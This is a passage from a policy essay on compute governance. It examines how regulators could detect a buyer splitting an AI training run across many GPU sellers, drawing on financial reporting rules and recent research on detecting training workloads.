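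No comparable offense exists for compute. If Congress created one, few company lawyers would approve splitting orders to stay under a threshold. But prosecutors would have to prove why a buyer used ten sellers, and GPU buyers often do so innocently because no single seller has enough. The Internal Revenue Service has also used the cash offense to seize accounts from small businesses that had deposited legally earned cash in amounts under $10,000, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019.

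The cash rule for ordinary businesses, such as car dealers, fits repeated rentals better than the rule for banks. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business must report within 15 days once the payments it has received for one transaction, or several related ones, exceed $10,000 in a 12-month period. Under a similar rule, a GPU seller would keep a running total instead of resetting it each day. By day 90, each seller's total for the buyer using ten sellers would be 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, only a tenth of what the buyer has used.

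These rules also depend on what the seller knows. A casino counts as knowing about a customer's transactions if any employee learned of them at work, including from the casino's books and logs, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313*, a copy of the casino rule. Similar wording would only partly help when a compute provider's invoices add up to a large total that nobody has calculated, because some employee must still have looked at them. A compute rule could require the provider to add up each customer's invoices every month.

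The cash rule produces around 20 million reports a year, partly because its threshold has stayed at $10,000 since the early 1970s, when $10,000 bought more than seven times what it buys now. A fixed compute threshold could likewise cover more ordinary customers over time, because they use more FLOP every year.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, uses looser wording. It tells countries to require identity checks on one-off customers whose transactions exceed 15,000 dollars or euros, whether in one operation or in several that appear to be linked. The rule has no one-day limit, so a currency exchange that sees the same customer three days running has to consider the three visits together. But two firms may judge the same visits differently. Daily orders for the same GPUs from the same account would surely appear linked to a single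 seller, but if a buyer spreads the orders across ten sellers, none of them can see that its order is linked to the others.

### Large traders

Futures regulators collect positions from all brokers and add them up. Every day, brokers and clearing firms report to the CFTC each customer whose position in a market has reached a set level. Traders often use several brokers, so the CFTC also collects information on who owns and controls the accounts. The CFTC says the reported positions usually make up 70 to 90 percent of all open contracts in a market. It keeps individual positions confidential and publishes weekly totals for groups of traders.

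This method would detect the ten-seller buyer. Suppose sellers had to report every customer that used more than 50,000 H100-hours in a month, which is about 69 GPUs running continuously and costs $137,000. Each of the ten sellers supplies 72,000 GPU-hours in 30 days, so all ten would report the buyer, and the regulator would see the full 720,000. But if the buyer rented 50 GPUs from each of twenty sellers, it would stay below the reporting level at each one, and none would report it.

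The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, gave more of the work to the trader. Under its 2011 rule, anyone who traded two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or ten times as much in a month, had to register for an ID number and give it to every broker they used. Brokers kept records under that number and gave them to the SEC on request. They also had to watch for customers who should have registered but hadn't.

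An AI developer could similarly register once and give its number to all ten sellers. This would link the developer's own count, as in the EU and California, to the sellers' records. Registering would be easy for honest developers, but catching dishonest ones would depend on the sellers noticing something wrong, and a seller would see little unusual in one customer renting 100 GPUs.

### Derivatives after 2008

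Private derivatives contracts had no such system when the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Regulators couldn't quickly find out who was exposed to Lehman, partly because different firms recorded the same company under different names. The G20 governments agreed in 2009 that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories, which are central databases open to regulators. They later backed a worldwide system of legal entity identifiers (LEIs), 20-character codes that each identify one company. A public database lists each company's name and address and, since 2017, any direct and ultimate parents that include it in their consolidated accounts. More than two million companies have an LEI.

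The collected trade data was hard to use at first. In March 2013, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said the agency's staff couldn't use the new data to find the "London Whale", a JPMorgan trader whose positions had lost the bank about $6 billion. Firms were describing similar trades in different formats. In the EU, both sides have to report each trade, and for years the repositories failed to match many of the paired reports. Regulators standardized the reports in stages, and firms had to pay to rebuild their systems each time. A compute repository would probably have the same trouble, since one of Megaspeed's "computing modules" might be eight GPUs or 72.

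The collapse of Archegos, an American investment firm, is the closest parallel in finance to the ten-seller problem. In early 2021, Archegos had enormous bets on a few stocks through private swaps with several banks. Each bank knew its own share but not the total. When the stocks fell that March, the banks lost more than $10 billion. US reporting rules for this kind of swap took effect only that November. If they had taken effect earlier, regulators would have had the data to calculate Archegos's total positions, but someone would still have had to do the calculation.

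### Where compute differs from money

Compute is in some ways easier to track than money. A person can leave cash in ten banks for a year before combining it, but the parts of a training run split across sellers have to exchange updates during the run or pass a checkpoint from one seller to the next. Sellers can record that traffic.

Splitting can also be less useful to an evader. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a hypothetical scheme in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of what they are computing, and an inspector later checks a random sample of chips. It proves that a developer can't lower the chance of detection by spreading the same run over more chips for less time each. If each chip saves one snapshot per 1,000 hours on average, a run of 2.16 million GPU-hours leaves about 2,160 snapshots however the developer divides it. Spreading them over more chips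 makes it more likely that a sampled chip has one. Cash thresholds lack this property, but the scheme needs special chip software and access to the chips.

Delay is a bigger problem with compute than in finance. A bank can freeze an account months after a suspicious deposit. But once a developer has trained a model, it can copy the model to its own machines, and cutting off its access to the rented GPUs no longer achieves much.

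### A provisioning audit, step by step

Avellar and Grunewald designed their audits of cloud companies for export control. Before the November rule, they considered a future in which BIS let foreign providers buy American chips only if the providers capped the compute they supplied to some customers. BIS would then need a way to check that providers stayed under the cap.

The provider first groups its bills, its records of which customer got which machines, and any readings of chip use or power under one identifier per customer. It then converts each customer's chip-hours into FLOP. At 40 percent of peak speed, this gives the same 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP over 90 days for each of our ten sellers.

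If the provider can't measure the share of peak speed, it may use a default or estimate it from power consumption. A seller that assumed 30 percent would report 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP for the same rental. It would be better if sellers also reported the chip model and hours, so that the regulator could apply the same percentage to everyone.

Next, the provider adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the sum with the hours it billed. If it has left out a job, the two figures won't agree. Finally, it reports the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

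Because the audit is fairly invasive, Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting it, for instance to customers in high-risk places who use more than "Y GPU-hours in a quarter". They don't give a value for Y. All ten sellers would have to report our buyer if Y were 200,000, but none would if it were 250,000. If the buyer started on February 15, each seller would supply only 108,000 GPU-hours in the first quarter and the same in the second, so none would have to report the buyer even at the lower limit. A rolling 90-day total would avoid this.

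Reporting twice a year is also too slow for short rentals. A buyer who starts a run on January 1 finishes at the end of March, but the regulator doesn't hear about it until July. With monthly reports, the regulator could learn in early February that the combined total had passed 10^24 FLOP, with nearly two months of the run left.

Avellar and Grunewald recognize that customers could split their work among several providers, and say the audit would probably need a platform for providers to share information. Their model is Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets banks that register with FinCEN exchange information about suspected money laundering and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. But sharing under 314(b) is voluntary and starts from a suspicion, and none of our ten sellers has reason to suspect anything. The CFTC's routine daily reports look like a better model.

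Avellar and Grunewald rate the audit "medium" for effectiveness, meaning that it gives useful assurance but a sophisticated actor could get around it. They base their ratings on judgment, not tests. Nobody has yet used such audits to enforce export controls, and no system exists for accrediting outside auditors.

### Telling training from other work

An audit of this kind counts compute used for inference, such as running a chatbot, as well as compute used for training. This is acceptable for some purposes because, as Heim and colleagues point out, a customer's total is an upper limit on any single job, so a customer below the threshold can't have trained a model above it. If the total is above the threshold, a regulator would want to know what the compute was for.

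Heim and colleagues would work this out from information that providers mostly already have. Bills show which machines a customer had and for how long, and are very hard for the customer to falsify. Providers also record power consumption and network traffic between machines to keep their clusters running. Some also record how busy each chip and its memory are.

The simplest test uses only the bill, because a customer who rents a large, tightly linked cluster is more likely to be training a model than one who rents scattered machines. A finer test uses patterns in how the machines run. A large training run in 2024 kept its chips busy at a fairly constant level, sent data between them in regular patterns, and exchanged little data with the outside world. The provider would also ask the customer what the job was and follow up if the answer didn't match the pattern.

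The evidence for this in 2024 came mostly from the laboratory. Heim and colleagues cite software that could tell which of ten kinds of model an AI job used with 95 percent accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. They doubted that it would do as well in a commercial data center, where software and hardware vary more, and thought even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed reliable, privacy-preserving classification as an unsolved problem, and warned that customers might add noise or split jobs among accounts and providers.

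*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports better results than the earlier work. It used nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. In 1,404 test runs on nine GPU models, the software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training jobs and improving the software. Its accuracy was 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguises of a kind it hadn't encountered, made by evaders who could study an earlier version of the software. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised jobs that ran on several GPUs, but no test used more than eight GPUs at once.

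Training uses more energy per token than inference, which is a reason to expect it to remain visible. It takes about three times the computation because the developer has to calculate corrections to the model as well as its output. A developer can spread the extra energy use over time or train less, but can't train without it.

Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when few jobs are training. Rahman and Tajdari report that their software caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. Suppose a provider has 10,000 jobs in a month, of which 100 are training. The software would flag 99 of those and about 300 others, so three quarters of its flags would be wrong. Checking only customers whose total compute use is large would cut false alarms. Even a correct flag isn't evidence of wrongdoing, because most companies that train models have nothing to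 hide.

The readings also have to be genuine. Faked readings are less of a problem when a provider monitors its own customers than when a regulator monitors a provider, but customers who rent "bare metal" machines run all the software on them and could falsify its readings. The provider could then use measurements from outside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe on the power supply of a single H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that were new to their software.

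Doing this for a whole building is harder. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests its methods on simulated data because real measurements were lacking. Its simulated data centers have one dominant job, with smaller ones in the background. Our buyer's job on 100 GPUs would be one of the background jobs at any large seller.

### Joining up the ten sellers

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a two-stage method for detecting this kind of split. First, each provider checks a job's total compute, its speed in operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines against a limit for each. A job over all three limits counts as training, and a job over any one of them counts as possible training. The second stage takes one customer's possible training jobs across all providers and adds up those that run one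 after another, as well as those that run at the same time and exchange more than a certain amount of data.

The speed limit is clever because it applies before a customer's total has built up. Seferis and Fist would set it so that a customer below the limit would need at least three or four years to reach the compute threshold, by which time the model would be out of date. The table gives the three-year limit as a number of H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed.

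| Compute threshold | Speed limit | 100 GPUs at one seller | All 1,000 GPUs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 27 H100s | Over | Over |
| 10^25 FLOP | 267 H100s | Under | Over |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2,670 H100s | Under | Under |

At 10^25, the EU's threshold, no seller would see anything unusual, but a body with all ten reports could flag the buyer on the first day. The buyer might be innocent, since it would take 293 days to reach the threshold and plans to stop after 90. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect to deal with few customers. At 10^24, the limit of 27 GPUs would flag many small companies.

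Their method's assumptions suit frontier training better than spot rental. They assume that fewer than ten providers can supply a frontier run, and that all of these providers verify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a central body. But hundreds of companies could supply 100 GPUs. The first stage could also drop our buyer's jobs before anyone adds them up. At a threshold of 10^25, a daily order for 100 GPUs is under the limits for compute and speed, so it counts as possible training only if the machines have fast links.

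Heim and colleagues also argue that if a threshold is just above the compute used for today's largest models and the next generation needs ten times as much, a developer would have to find more than ten large providers to keep each part below the threshold. This is persuasive for frontier developers, but it depends on the run being many times larger than the threshold. A run of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP needs only two sellers to keep both parts under 10^25.

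Seferis and Fist say their method fails when training sites exchange almost no data. They thought frontier runs would be easy to detect even if the sites exchanged a thousand times less data, but this is doubtful for smaller runs. A participant in the Covenant-72B run sent about 2 gigabytes every 21 minutes, or around 140 gigabytes a day, and plenty of ordinary customers transfer that much. The regular timing might still reveal the training. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends using chip tracking, whistleblowers and forensic accounting as well as network traffic.

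Our ten sellers would therefore have to report several facts, most of which they already have.

| Fact to report | Where the seller gets it | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common code for the customer and its ultimate parent | Identity check | That ten accounts belong to one buyer | The parent may be concealed |
| Chip model and GPU-hours for each day | Bills | The buyer's total compute | Someone else may have used the hours |
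| Largest number of GPUs in use at once | Bills | The buyer's combined speed | Different sellers' peaks may fall on different days |
| Data sent to and from other providers | Network records | Whether the ten jobs could be one run | Efficient methods send little |
| Whether the customer is renting for someone else | The customer's declaration | That there is another buyer to identify | The customer may lie |

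### Shell companies, resellers and foreign sellers

If the buyer rents through ten shell companies, one for each seller, the reports will show ten small customers. LEIs would help only if each company had one and reported its parent truthfully. Even then, the LEI database records corporate parents, not the people who own them. Congress ordered a register of company owners, but FinCEN exempted American companies from it in March 2025. Avellar and Grunewald recommend commercial services that search company filings for hidden links, but these services depend on the filings being accurate and complete.

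Banks have the same difficulty with cash. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) builds on an earlier ruling about a person who owned three companies and regularly used one's account to pay the others' bills. A bank presumes that companies with a common owner are independent, and adds their cash together only if it finds that they aren't run separately, for instance because they share staff and premises. Compute providers could look for similar signs, such as ten accounts, each with a different seller, that use the same payment card or log in from the same addresses. Each seller would see only one of the accounts, so sellers would have to share payment and login details as well as totals, which is much more intrusive than reporting GPU-hours.

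A reseller creates the opposite problem, because it appears as one very large customer when it may have hundreds of small ones. If both the provider and the reseller report, a regulator that adds up the reports will count the same hours twice. Futures regulators have long dealt with this, because foreign brokers often pool their customers' trades in a single "omnibus" account. The CFTC can demand the names of the customers behind such an account. A compute regulator would need the same power, and anyone filing a report would have to state whether the customer also resells compute.

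Foreign sellers may not report at all. If four of the ten sellers are outside the scheme, the regulator sees 600 GPUs instead of 1,000. That is still over the 267-GPU speed limit, so partial coverage can be enough. But a buyer who knows which sellers report can avoid them. Heim and colleagues suggest an international body like FATF, with advanced chips available only to countries that take part. FATF has some success with such pressure because banks everywhere need dollars. The United States has similar power over chips for now, though many data centers already have a few hundred GPUs to rent out.

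### Who would pay, and with what

Sharing customer records would help most with runs between about 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Few customers buy that much compute, but one who splits the purchase can look ordinary to each seller. Much larger runs stand out at every seller even when split, and at 10^23 FLOP the list of customers would be too long to be much use to a regulator.

Competition law is a serious objection to having providers share customer data. A provider that knew how many GPUs a customer rented elsewhere could use this to set its price, and ten providers with the same information could divide up customers without discussing it. Heim and colleagues raise this problem but don't resolve it. An arrangement like the CFTC's would largely avoid it, because providers would report to a government body, which would contact a provider only about a particular customer and wouldn't disclose what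 that customer rents from others.

Customers may also object that their totals are trade secrets. A rival could infer from a sudden jump in a developer's GPU-hours that a new model is on the way. Seferis and Fist would replace names with identifiers, but that offers limited protection. LEIs are public, so if providers scrambled them with a standard formula, anyone with the data could scramble all two million or so codes the same way and look for matches. Scrambling them with a secret key held by the government body would prevent this. The body would still know each customer's identity and total, as the CFTC does for futures traders, and its database would be an obvious target for hackers and foreign intelligence services.

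Privacy law also complicates reporting on foreign customers. European judges have twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States, and Heim and colleagues expect similar challenges if American providers have to report European customers. They suggest that providers report to the customer's own government, which could pass on some of the information. A company's GPU-hours are usually not personal data, so most of the conflict would be over the names of owners and individual users. Software that classifies jobs may also reveal something about a customer's methods, even if it reads only power and memory use. Providers could reasonably keep those readings and send on only the classification.

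The burden on small providers depends on what they have to do. They already calculate GPU-hours for their bills, so a monthly list of large customers would be little extra work. Classifying jobs is much harder, because a provider needs examples of different jobs on each kind of cluster it rents out. Heim and colleagues worry that demanding rules would strengthen the largest companies. But exempting small providers altogether would defeat the purpose. A seller whose only business was renting 100 H100s around the clock would earn about $2.4 million a year, so an exemption for sellers with revenue under $5 million could cover all ten of our buyer's suppliers. It would be fairer for every seller to report identities and hours, and for larger providers or the regulator to classify jobs. The regulator could ask for more data once a combined total looked high.
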